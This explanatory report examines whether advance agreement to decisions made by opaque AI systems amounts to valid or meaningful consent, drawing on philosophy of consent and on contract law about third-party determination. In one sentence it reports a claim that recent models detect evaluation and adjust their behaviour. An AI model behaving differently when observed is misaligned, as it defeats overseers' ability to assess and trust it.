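# Does agreeing to decisions by an opaque system count as meaningful consent?

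## What consent does, and what makes an AI decision-maker opaque

Consent is an act by which one person makes it permissible for another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Medicine, commerce and private life all depend on it, and in each of them people are now also asked to agree in advance to a decision that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will make about them. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, employers to set pay, and hospitals to recommend treatment. The person who agrees usually has no idea how the system will reach its decision. Does agreement without that knowledge count as consent? If so, does it still serve the person in the way consent is supposed to?

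In this report, a system is opaque if the affected person cannot follow how it gets from input to decision, because the process is secret, too technical for that person, too complex for anyone, or changing. The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about or for. The deploying party is the firm, hospital or public body that uses the system.

Three examples recur in this report. Two companies sign a contract that sends any dispute between them to an AI arbitrator. A phone company turns a customer away because an automated credit score is too low, as in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A doctor tells a patient that a model recommends a particular treatment.

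### What consent changes

Consent can change whether an act wrongs someone. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of borrowing a mug. Taking it wrongs the owner unless the owner has given permission, in which case the same act wrongs nobody. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave this effect its usual name in the title of her article *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996).

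Consent gives a narrow permission. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as an act by which a person waives a right against some particular thing. A patient who agrees to let her doctor draw blood has not agreed to let anyone else do so, or to be hugged.

Consent can also give someone authority. Philosophers use the term "normative power" for the ability to change one's own or other people's rights and duties by following some procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of authority gives two simple cases: a promise puts a duty on the person who makes it, and consent gives someone else a permission. Accepting another's authority goes further, since it lets the other person create new duties later. A company that submits to an arbitrator, for example, must pay if the arbitrator's award requires it. *Consent, Interaction,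 and the Value of Shared Understanding*, an article in legal theory, therefore distinguishes permissive consent from consent to another's practical authority.

Consent also shifts risk from the person who acts to the person who consents. Bolinger imagines a world without consent, where surgery is permissible only if the patient really does want it, stably and all things considered. Arnold sincerely asks Beth to operate on him, but partway through he discovers that he did not want the surgery after all. Beth has now done him a serious wrong and may owe him compensation, although she did what he asked. In the real world, Arnold's consent would have protected her, and he would have borne the risk of misjudging his own wishes.

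Theorists disagree about whether consent also makes the act right. Hurd's survey, *The Normative Force of Consent*, separates accounts on which consent only bars later complaint, so that the act may still be a serious wrong, from accounts on which it removes the other party's obligation altogether. This difference matters in practice when the system is opaque. The deploying party and the customer can both call her click consent, but the deploying party may want it mainly as a defence against complaints, while the customer supposes she is permitting a fair assessment.

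### The conditions of validity

Consent is valid when it changes what others may do to the person who gives it. It usually requires competence, voluntariness and information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats "informed consent" as shorthand for all three. Competence is the ability to make the particular decision at hand, as the encyclopedia's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains, so a person might be competent to choose a phone tariff but not to choose between two operations. Voluntariness rules out coercion. According to *Informed Consent*, most philosophers define coercion as threatening to leave someone seriously worse off than she is now, or ought to be, if she refuses.

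Opaque systems mainly make it harder to meet the information condition, and scholars disagree about how much a person needs to understand. Millum and Bromwich require only that she understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They argue that nobody ever knows everything about a proposed act. People can validly enrol in a trial of an experimental vaccine, for example, even though the trial exists because the vaccine's safety is unknown. Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, sets a higher bar in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), where he holds that being informed requires knowing at least the main implications of saying yes.

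A company that signs the AI arbitration clause knows that it is agreeing, that it could decline, and that a particular system will make binding decisions in its disputes. That may well satisfy Millum and Bromwich's test. It is much less likely to satisfy Müller's, because the main implication of the clause is whatever the system later decides.

### What one click can cover

A single "I agree" button may carry several agreements at once, and they differ in what the person agrees to.

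One kind of consent is consent to the use of data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to be specific, informed and unambiguous, and *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) doubts that consent to AI training can be any of these when nobody can predict the downstream effects. Consent as commonly practised in computing is weaker still. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) traces this practice to the 1960s doctrine of "notice and choice", under which a data collector tells people what information it takes and what it does with it, then asks them to accept. Users can't easily work out how firms will combine that information with other data, and they tend to accept whatever terms they see because the terms are not negotiable.

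Another kind is consent to an act, such as surgery. A surgeon can describe an operation before it happens, though the description may mislead. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient, Vincent, who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the slim needle nurses use to draw blood, but the doctor means a far larger one. Millum and Bromwich ask what the doctor and patient communicated to each other, rather than what Vincent pictured. Vincent could still have looked at the needle before agreeing.

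The consent at issue here is advance agreement, which means agreeing, before a decision is made, to be bound by whatever the decider decides. Singh gives the example of an arbitration clause, by which the parties to a contract give up a jury trial. When they sign, there is no dispute or award to examine, but they can know who will hear the case, under which law, and on what evidence. This knowledge of the decider and the procedure substitutes for knowledge of the result. An opaque system weakens that substitute too, so advance agreement and opacity together pose a harder problem than either alone.

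According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, bioethicists usually disapprove of a similar kind of agreement, carte blanche consent, in which a patient accepts in advance whatever the physician thinks appropriate. The entry is less critical of "waiveable waivers", in which the patient leaves decisions to the doctor but can ask for them back.

The recurring situations involve different kinds of agreement. The arbitration clause is almost purely an advance agreement to accept a decision. The phone customer agrees mostly to the use of data, and then faces a refusal that the company might have been free to issue without asking. The patient consents to an act, and the model's part in choosing it may never be mentioned, although *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, counts an autonomous system's clinical output as a separate medical act. It matters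 which agreement a deploying party has, because even fully valid consent to data use does not show that anyone agreed to accept the resulting decision.

### Valid consent and meaningful consent

People who complain that a click was not "meaningful" often concede that it was binding. Meaningful consent here means valid consent that also gives the person real control over what happens, as consent is meant to do.

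An earlier version of the distinction comes from bioethics. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) separates two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorization, in which a patient understands what is proposed and authorizes it free from others' control. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of the relevant law or institution. A patient can sign a valid form without autonomously authorizing anything. Even professionals often confuse the two senses. An encyclopedia entry on the elements of *Informed Consent* reports polls in which most American physicians took the phrase to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

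Control requires more than a good authorization at the start. A patient can usually withdraw consent to an invasive procedure before or during it, but someone who sells a car cannot withdraw consent after signing. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this contrast to suggest that consent in medicine aims at ongoing control, while consent in commerce settles the matter once. It adds that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose all relevant information or to check that the other side has understood it. An agreement can therefore meet commercial standards and still leave the customer with no control over what follows.

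*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a test of control from the political philosopher Philip Pettit: whether people can in practice challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. Under the arbitration clause, both companies are competent, nobody forced them to agree, and they know the award will bind them. But if the loser cannot find out which facts counted against it, and no person or court can reopen the award, it lacks these abilities. Its consent may still be valid, even though its only choice was whether to sign and it had to guess during the proceedings which arguments would matter.

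A fair objection is that some people want to hand a decision over, and doing so is itself a way of using control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many patients would rather have their physicians make certain decisions. This seems right, and it means that delegation itself cannot be the problem. A person keeps a good deal of control if she can take the decision back, or if she picked the decider for qualities she could check. It is much harder to see what control she keeps if she irrevocably delegates to a decider she had no way to assess.

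### Opaque to whom?

Müller treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. A credit model may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the bank's analysts, so a description of it as opaque should specify to whom. He builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know some element that matters for understanding it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later rewrote this in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to a person who cannot access or survey every step of the justification. The later version is more useful for consent, because a rejected applicant who asks "why?" wants reasons she could assess, and a causal history of the computation would not give her any.

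Müller distinguishes three depths of opacity. In shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either, typically because a neural network has extracted from data patterns that its programmers did not put there and cannot fully explain. In deep opacity, no expert could know, even with the best efforts.

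His argument for deep opacity is that nobody can list in advance everything a dataset will reveal, because a future method, or a combination with another dataset, may extract more. Researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in databases that their owners had judged safe to publish. He concludes that people who cannot know everything their data will reveal cannot give informed consent to its use. The argument is strong for data, but it applies to advance agreement to a system's decisions only where those decisions are open-ended in a similar way. For example, a fixed scoring formula that a lender keeps secret is not deeply opaque, however little the applicant knows about it.

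### What could remove the opacity

Müller sorts cases by who doesn't know how the system reaches its decisions, but finding a remedy also requires asking why they don't know. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) describes Jenna Burrell's influential classification of three causes: intentional secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine-learning models themselves. Changes to the system after a person has agreed to its use should be added as a fourth.

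Disclosure can remove opacity that comes from secrecy. Rost's example is COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates the likelihood of reoffending and that some American courts consult at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in *State v. Loomis*, subject to written warnings, even though trade-secret protection prevented the court from verifying the method. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access. Parties that deploy such systems defend secrecy mainly by arguing that competitors would copy the system and applicants would "game" it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that these claims can also hide bad design and self-interest, and that a law can provide different information to different audiences, such as full details to an oversight body and less to applicants. This is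 sensible regulation, but it does less for consent, because applicants who don't understand the model themselves still have to rely on a regulator who does.

In principle, a person who lacks the expertise to understand a system can be taught or can consult a competent adviser, much as someone who cannot read a balance sheet can hire an accountant. In practice, few people will hire an expert over a phone contract. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also note that even people with the right training may be unable to examine a model, because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to work through.

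The most contested kind of opacity comes from complexity that even a system's makers cannot understand. One remedy is to choose a simpler model. *The Tyranny of Data?* warns that this may reduce accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the loss is often small and that the deploying party controls the degree of technical opacity through its choice of algorithm. They add that disclosing the system's objectives and training data can be useful even when no one understands its inner workings. Wood and Rebera are more pessimistic and hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in core respects, both in practice and in principle. They disagree partly because Cofone and Strandburg want enough information to hold a deploying party to account, while Wood and Rebera ask whether anyone can see how a given input became a given output. Simpler models also suit some uses better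 than others. A short list of weighted factors can often replace a neural network in lending, but not in a commercial dispute, where the system has to read the pleadings.

Rost argues that access may not be enough for the most capable systems. Recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and full access to their weights and training logs does not solve that. He also hypothesises, more broadly, that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than their overseers, but he bases this on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements.

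Humphreys's "at time t" matters because the system a person understood when she signed may have changed by the time it makes a decision about her. Wood and Rebera describe models that developers retrain within weeks or months, before reviewers can finish with the previous version, and systems allowed to rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code produced a result. The deployer could remove much of this opacity by freezing the version the person agreed to. A looser remedy is to specify the permitted changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration's Predetermined Change Control Plan does for medical devices that evolve after deployment. A consent form could do the same and require the deployer to ask again when a change goes beyond the plan.

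Different kinds of opacity may look the same to the affected person, who receives a decision without usable reasons. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes this point about secrecy and complexity, which differ in law but have similar effects on the people subject to them. For consent, though, the cause of the opacity affects what the parties owe each other. A lender that hides its formula has chosen to keep the customer ignorant and could disclose the formula at any time. Two companies that submit to a system nobody understands share the same ignorance, and both may have known this when they signed.

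## How ignorance can defeat consent, and when it does not

If nobody can tell what an opaque system will decide, perhaps nobody can consent to its decisions. The argument takes four steps:

1. A person can consent to something only if she knows what she is agreeing to.
2. Nobody can predict what an opaque system will decide, or explain how it reaches its decisions.
3. So a person who agrees to an opaque system's decisions does not know what she is agreeing to.
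4. So she cannot consent to those decisions.

*Can AI be Consentful?* raises a similar worry about the use of data. If the argument is sound, the arbitration clause, the phone company's credit check and the model's treatment recommendation all lack valid consent, however carefully anyone drafts the form. But the argument would also invalidate much of the consent that people ordinarily accept, including consent to drug trials and marriage, so at least one of its steps is probably too strict.

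### Can anyone predict or explain the decisions?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the second premise for AI in general. "You cannot know what a smarter system will do," he says in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, and he adds that such a system cannot explain itself in a way that a less intelligent listener would fully understand.

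In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any human. If a person could predict those decisions, she could make them herself, which would make her as smart as the system and contradict the definition of superintelligence.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that explaining a system's decision involves a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. The whole model would account for the decision, which follows entirely from the model and its input, but a useful explanation has to be simpler than the model and still keep all the information relevant to the decision. He concludes that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle.

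These results support the impossibility argument less than they seem to, because they show only that people cannot predict every decision a system makes, and consent rarely requires that. If an arbitrator may only award something between zero and the sum claimed, the parties know the range of possible awards however intelligent the arbitrator is. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a system's behaviour statistically, better than chance. In one of his examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could expect it to play well.

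He also aims his central claims at superintelligent systems in novel and unrestricted domains, and he places AI systems in general on a spectrum from completely explainable to completely unexplainable. A model that answers yes or no to a phone contract is very different from the case his proof covers, and the company can count how often the model turns people down. For a system like this, the second premise is true only in the modest sense that the applicant can't tell which of two answers she will get, or why.

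### Radical ignorance and the institutions around consent

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, the philosopher Etye Steinberg (2024) raises a similar difficulty without assuming that the system is smarter than anyone. He considers systems that change how they operate over time. A user who agrees to such a system's terms cannot know what it will later become, a problem Steinberg calls radical ignorance. Better disclosure would not solve it, because the missing information does not exist yet. So far, he agrees with the impossibility argument that users cannot give fully informed consent to this kind of AI.

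But radical ignorance also occurs outside AI, in settings where people do seem able to consent. So radical ignorance alone can't defeat consent, and something else must distinguish the cases where consent is valid from those where it isn't. Steinberg argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under "institutional, autonomy-protecting conditions". In effect, he accepts the second premise, at least for systems that change themselves, and rejects the first.

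Consent to some medical treatments plausibly survives the patient's ignorance. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, summarises the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences, which give people knowledge they could not have had beforehand and may also change their preferences and values. Psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy may be one. A patient cannot fully know in advance what the treatment will be like or how she will judge it afterwards. Yet *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as a precisely limited waiver, and she can know its limits: who may give her which drug, and when. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss Daniel Villiger's related argument that consent to transformative treatments can be valid even though nothing could remove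 the patient's ignorance beforehand.

In describing his wider project, Steinberg speaks of background norms, which suggests that the conditions that would make the difference are rules that apply whatever the individual manages to negotiate. These rules must also protect autonomy, the person's ability to decide for herself, which takes more than keeping her from harm. A cap on interest rates, for example, protects a borrower's welfare but doesn't give her any more say over how a lender treats her.

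Clinical research has norms that fit this description, although they come from research ethics and not from Steinberg. Researchers must tell participants the risks they know of and any conflicts of interest, and participants may withdraw at any time without reprisal. Someone who joins a drug trial may have no idea what the drug will do to her over several months, but she can expect to hear about any new danger researchers discover, and she can leave.

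Suppose the AI arbitrator's provider retrains it every few months, and the two companies have a dispute three years after signing. The system that decides their case did not exist when they signed. If the provider never announced its changes and neither company could leave, they are like trial participants who may not withdraw and are not told about a new version of the drug. By the standard of clinical research, their consent to the later system looks weak.

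An unlimited right to withdraw would not fix this, because whichever company expected to lose would use it. A better rule would require the provider to publish each substantial change with test results, and let either company leave within a set period if no dispute had begun. A company that stayed would still not know how the arbitrator would rule, but it would have had a real chance to reconsider relying on the system.

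Yampolskiy told Daily Philosophy that courts and democracy hold people in check partly because people differ so little in intelligence, and that the same institutions would "fail miserably" against a superintelligence nobody could punish. This is a serious objection to relying on institutions if they have to restrain the system itself. In lending and arbitration, however, they mostly have to restrain the lender or the provider, and courts can fine a company whether or not anyone understands its model.

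Another doubt is whether the institutions support consent or replace it. Pozen and Levinson (2026) divide legal strategies into those that strengthen consent and those that accommodate its failure, and ask whether these are enough to protect vulnerable parties and serve the values behind consent. On this division, a right to leave after an update strengthens the companies' consent. A public body that inspected every arbitrator and banned the bad ones might protect the companies just as well, but they would be relying on the inspector, and their signature would explain very little. Steinberg's view therefore depends on his insistence that the conditions protect autonomy. Without it, "valid though uninformed" could mean only that the person is unlikely to be hurt.

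### The right not to know

Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, think consent is often valid despite ignorance because the person chose not to know. They defend consent to unread privacy policies by appealing to the right not to know, an idea from bioethics that a person can refuse information and still give valid consent. The weaker form of this right means only that she has no duty to learn the information, while under the stronger form others wrong her if they force it on her. Preventing serious harm to someone else could override either form.

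They give several grounds for the right. If a patient may refuse surgery that would benefit her, she may surely refuse information, since refusing information usually does less damage. Knowledge can also hurt. Their character Sophie, for example, declines to look at everything Google has collected about her because she knows it would make her extremely anxious and she could change little of it. And a person who decides what to learn is governing herself, much as she does when she decides who may get into her car.

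Refusing information is less like refusing surgery than it seems. A patient who refuses surgery keeps her rights unchanged, so nobody may operate, whereas a person who refuses information and then agrees has given someone else permission. Her refusal to read may deserve complete respect, but we still have to ask how much she has permitted.

Chomanski and Lauwaert answer with a case from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A Jehovah's Witness asks his doctors to do everything possible for him and not to tell him whether that includes blood transfusions. If they transfuse him, he cannot fairly accuse them of assault. Chomanski and Lauwaert's online equivalent is Ignoramus, who visits the European Parliament's website, skips the linked cookie policy and clicks "I accept". The policy was one click away, so he exercised his right not to know, and his consent is presumptively valid.

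The details of the Witness case suggest that a person must know roughly what she is choosing not to know. Chomanski and Lauwaert contrast the first Witness with a second who doesn't know that a transfusion is likely and has not asked not to be told. They judge the second man's consent suspect and say that the only difference is his failure to exercise his right not to know. But the first man also knew that a transfusion might happen, while the second may never have thought of it. This seems to explain at least as much of why only the first man's consent holds.

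Their reply to another objection also depends on rough knowledge. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that appeals to autonomy cannot justify ignorance of crucial information, because people need that information to govern their own lives. Chomanski and Lauwaert respond mainly with evidence that internet users already know the crucial facts. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought companies tracked most or all of what they did online or on their phones, and another 19% thought companies tracked some of it. Caleb Fuller found that 89% of his respondents knew Google collected personal data and 87% knew it recorded searches. They knew less about what Google did with the data, though many overestimated the number of uses.

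That is decent evidence about data collection, at least for Google, but it is little evidence about automated decisions. An applicant may know that companies record her purchases but not that a score built from such records will determine whether she can have a phone contract. If she has never heard of the score, she hasn't declined to learn about it.

The right to decline information also applies only when there is information to decline. Ignoramus could have opened the cookie policy. When a lender keeps its formula secret, the lender has chosen the applicant's ignorance. If a system will change in ways nobody can foresee, nobody can explain those changes in advance. A person can still go ahead knowing this, but she is then taking a risk rather than declining an explanation, and whether her consent is valid depends on whether she knew about the risk and was free to avoid it.

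### Choosing without probabilities

Chomanski and Lauwaert point out that decision theory has well-studied rules for choosing when people can't estimate how likely each outcome is. They are replying to critics of online consent, who say that users can't make reasonable decisions in that situation. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, and maximax the option with the best best case. The Hurwicz rule takes an average of each option's best and worst cases, weighted by how optimistic the person is.

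To illustrate these rules with invented figures, suppose a company facing a possible claim of €100,000 must choose between an AI arbitrator and a court. Arbitration costs €5,000 whatever happens, so the company would lose between €5,000 and €105,000. In court it would lose nothing if it won and recovered its costs, and €140,000 if it lost and had to pay both sides' lawyers. The company should choose the arbitrator under maximin and the court under maximax. Under the Hurwicz rule, it should choose the arbitrator unless it puts more than seven-eighths of the weight on the best case. To apply any of these rules, the company doesn't need to know how the arbitrator reasons or how often it rules for defendants.

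The company does need to know the best and worst possible outcomes. If the arbitrator could also order it to hand over its patents, or do things nobody had thought to list, none of the three rules would give a reliable answer. So Chomanski and Lauwaert are right that a person can reasonably agree without knowing the probabilities, but their reply doesn't cover someone who doesn't know what the possible outcomes are.

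They also model how people decide how much to find out. In the model, a person searches for information as long as she expects the next piece to be worth more than the effort of getting it, then acts on what she has. So it can be reasonable to buy a book at an airport without reading the reviews. More effort is justified when more is at stake, so a habit that makes sense for cookies may be careless for a clause that covers every future dispute.

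### Ignorance, autonomy and the duty to disclose

Harris and Keywood's objection relies on the assumption that ignorance of crucial facts deprives a person of autonomy. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (2024), James Stacey Taylor claims that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. On his view, consent has stricter requirements about what the person knows, so ignorance can undermine her consent even when her decision is fully autonomous. The reason to inform patients is therefore concern for their consent, not for their autonomy.

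An applicant might believe that an employee will read her file when in fact a model will score it. If she decided to apply without pressure, then on Taylor's view her decision can be fully autonomous, but whether she consented to the scoring is a separate question. If he is right, Harris and Keywood are mistaken that ignorance destroys self-government. That would support Chomanski and Lauwaert on autonomy but not on validity, because showing that someone autonomously chose to remain ignorant would not by itself show that her consent was valid. The disagreement depends largely on what autonomy means. Harris and Keywood mean control over one's own destiny, which a person clearly can lose through ignorance, even if every choice she makes is her own.

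As the last section explained, Millum and Bromwich think that to consent, people need to understand little more than that they are consenting, and to what. Their later article, *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), explains why researchers must nevertheless disclose far more than participants must understand. They wrote it in response to evidence that trial participants often misunderstand the basics. In one study of American cancer patients in trials, 29% wrongly agreed that research had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If participants must understand everything the researcher has to disclose, as the standard view holds, many of these people never validly consented.

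Millum and Bromwich test the standard view with two cases about a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it, and otherwise says the same thing. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. His ignorance therefore can't explain the difference. The explanation is that the second researcher controlled his decision by withholding relevant information.

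A defender of the standard view might say that a participant has to understand everything he could find out, since the researcher in the second case could have told him about risk C. Millum and Bromwich reply by changing the first case so that an acquaintance of the participant has just read an unpublished study describing risk C. The participant could now learn of the risk, but it would be odd to say that his consent fails because his acquaintance didn't mention it.

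They conclude that the duty to disclose exists to prevent illegitimate control. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in terms he can be expected to follow, because impenetrable jargon controls his decision just as silence does. If she does all this and he still fails to understand some of it, his consent can be valid. *Advance research directives*, which discusses consent given ahead of research with only limited disclosure, also separates the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. It treats consent as a communication between people rather than a decision that one maximally informed person makes alone.

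On this account, whether consent to an opaque system is valid depends largely on what the deploying party knows. If a provider has found that its arbitrator is unreliable on handwritten evidence and doesn't disclose this, it may invalidate the consent of a company whose case rests on old handwritten ledgers. If nobody has discovered the flaw and the provider has warned that there may be unknown flaws, the consent is still valid.

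This gives the provider an incentive not to look for risks. Millum and Bromwich discuss a researcher who hasn't kept up with her field and so fails to mention a well-known risk. They say that she breaches a professional duty to maintain her expertise but that the participant's consent is still valid, because she could not control him with information she did not have. This result is awkward for AI because a lender can test its own model for errors and an applicant can't. If the lender avoids testing so that it will have nothing to disclose, it controls what the applicant gets to consider nearly as effectively as if it had hidden the results. Ignorance should probably count as withholding, then, but only when it is deliberate.

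### Ignorance of what?

The cases above involve people who do not know what they are permitting, how likely each outcome is, or how the system will reach its decision. These kinds of ignorance affect consent differently, but the impossibility argument groups them together as ignorance of "what she is agreeing to."

Ignorance damages consent most when a person doesn't know what she is permitting. For Millum and Bromwich, she has to understand how her consent changes what others may do. In an advance agreement, that means understanding which disputes the decider's power covers, what it can order, and against whom. A company can know all this about an arbitrator whose rulings it cannot predict. Even if a system changes after signing, the company can still know what it has permitted, provided that the limits on the system's powers stay the same. Steinberg's problem is worst when the powers grow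 as well, for example when a tool that once suggested settlements starts to impose them.

Ignorance of how likely each outcome is does not usually defeat consent. The trial participant in the first of Millum and Bromwich's cases could not have estimated the likelihood of risks that nobody had discovered. Consent is in doubt when the deploying party knows the odds and hides them, or offers figures it has no basis for. Ji warns that a probability or score can make a deeply uncertain future look like a calculable risk. If a provider advertises "92% agreement with human arbitrators" but measured that figure on a version it has since replaced, its customers may be less able to consent than if it had admitted that it didn't know the current rate.

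Ignorance of how an opaque system reaches its decision is often the kind that matters least to consent. Someone can consent to lend a friend her car without knowing why he wants it. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* allows that some uses of black-box AI in clinical care are compatible with informed consent, if they meet certain conditions. The method matters more when it is part of what the person agreed to. Companies that choose arbitration agree to a hearing as well as a result, and they may reasonably expect the arbitrator to consider their evidence. They can consent without knowing how a neural network weighs a document, but if they don't know whether it reads the documents at all, they don't know what they have agreed to.

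## Agreeing to be bound by a decision someone else will make

Long before AI models existed, people agreed to decisions they could not foresee. A contract can let one party fix a price or an outcome later, or it can leave that to an outsider, which lawyers call third-party determination. Courts in Europe and America routinely enforce both kinds of term, but legal systems differ on what the parties must settle in advance, whether the decider must give them reasons, and what a court will review afterwards.

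### The fair-minded person

Two Romans formed a partnership and agreed that Nerva, a mutual friend, would set their shares. Nerva gave one two-thirds and the other a third. Somebody asked Proculus, a jurist of the first century AD, whether the split was binding. His answer survives in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533.

According to the Roman jurist Proculus, people who submit a dispute to an arbitrator must obey the award, even if it is unfair. But if they leave a term of their contract to someone else, even someone they chose by name, they need only accept what a fair-minded person would have decided (*arbitrium boni viri*, "the judgment of a good man"). Paul, a later jurist, added that a court could correct such a decision if it was manifestly unfair.

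This standard applies to the shares, not Nerva's reasoning, so a judge who knew what each partner had contributed could decide whether two-thirds was fair without asking Nerva.

Roman law was more cautious about sales, because the price had to be certain. Jurists disagreed for centuries about whether "the price Titius names" was certain enough. Justinian ruled in 530 that the sale was good if Titius named a price and void if he could not or would not. But there was no sale if the seller told the buyer to pay whatever the buyer thought fair.

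### Germany and France

The German Civil Code turned the Roman standard into a default rule. If a contract lets one party determine what is owed, § 315 presumes that this party must use equitable discretion. An inequitable figure does not bind the other side, and a court then sets the figure. German courts have reviewed gas suppliers' price increases under this rule. The party that sets the figure can announce it without giving reasons, but in court it must give reasons that show the figure is equitable.

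Sections 317–319 give a third party more leeway than a contracting party. The third party's determination binds unless it is *obviously* inequitable, and the party who objects has to prove that. German courts apply a similar test to experts who establish a fact or a value, and the Federal Court of Justice has treated an expert's report as obviously incorrect when its reasoning had such gaps that even another specialist could not check the result. No other contract rule in this section comes as close to a rule about opacity. If a court applied it to a model whose output no specialist could check, the output would not bind, even if the figure was right.

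The parties can give up most of this protection by leaving the matter to the third party's "free discretion". A court will then generally not replace the figure, and the contract fails if the third party never decides.

French law requires the parties to settle more in advance. Under article 1163 of the Civil Code, the performance a party owes must be determined or determinable. It is determinable if it can be worked out from the contract, trade usage or the parties' earlier dealings without a new agreement. French courts used to strike down long-term supply contracts because nobody could work out at signing what the supplier would later charge. The Court of Cassation abandoned that position in 1995, and a 2016 reform wrote the change into the code.

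Article 1164 now lets the parties to a framework contract, a master agreement for later orders, agree that one of them will set the price. Article 1165 lets a service provider set the price if the parties didn't agree on one before the work was done. In both cases, the party that sets the price must justify the amount if the other side contests it. If the price is abusive, a court can award damages or end the contract, but these articles don't let it set a new price. A supplier that uses an opaque pricing model will find it hard to justify an amount, because showing that the model produced it isn't enough.

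Article 1592 of the French Civil Code lets a buyer and seller leave the price to a third party's estimate, and the third party does not have to give reasons. If the third party cannot or will not make the estimate, there is no sale unless another third party makes one. Courts will overturn the estimate only for gross error.

### English experts and employers

In *Sudbrook Trading Estate v Eggleton* (1982), tenants had an option to buy their premises at a price that two valuers would agree, one appointed by each side. The landlord refused to appoint a valuer and argued that without one there was no price and so no contract. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the parties had in substance agreed on a fair and reasonable price. The valuers were only a way of finding that price, so the court could find it another way. Lord Fraser thought the result might differ if the contract named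 a particular valuer, or one with special knowledge such as the company's auditor, because the choice of person might then be essential.

His distinction matters when a contract sends disputes to a named AI model that the provider has since withdrawn. If the parties wanted a fair valuation and picked the model for convenience, a court can supply the valuation. If they specifically wanted that model's judgment, the clause probably fails. American courts faced much the same question after the National Arbitration Forum stopped taking consumer cases in 2009, and they disagreed about whether clauses naming it were still enforceable.

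English courts rarely interfere with an expert's decision when the parties have agreed to be bound by it. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the price of a company depended on its sales figures, and the two sides' accountants disagreed about them. An independent firm of accountants determined the figure without giving reasons, and the contract made its determination final and binding. The Court of Appeal refused to consider whether the figure was right. It would set aside a determination only for fraud, collusion or a material departure from the expert's instructions, such as valuing shares in the wrong company, or valuing machinery himself when the contract told him to hire a specialist valuer.

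Under English law, an expert's decision can bind both parties even if the expert made a serious mistake, but the expert can be liable for that mistake. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman Rutley* (1975), the House of Lords allowed a man who had sold his shares at an auditor's valuation to sue the auditor for negligence.

English courts scrutinise a decision-maker more closely when it is also a party to the contract. Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared at sea in 2009. His contract denied death benefits to his widow if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the Supreme Court held by three to two that BP could not rely on that opinion, because its evidence was not strong enough to outweigh the inherent improbability of suicide. Lady Hale pointed out that a party in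 BP's position has a conflict of interest. The court may therefore ask whether that party considered the right matters and ignored the wrong ones, as well as whether any reasonable decision-maker could have reached the result.

An employer that let an opaque model set discretionary bonuses would face the same questions, and it could not answer the question about process if it could not find out which factors the model had used. The phone customer who was turned away because of her credit score cannot rely on *Braganza*, because she had no contract yet. She might be able to rely on it later if she had a contract that let the company cut her credit limit at its discretion.

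### American open prices and empty promises

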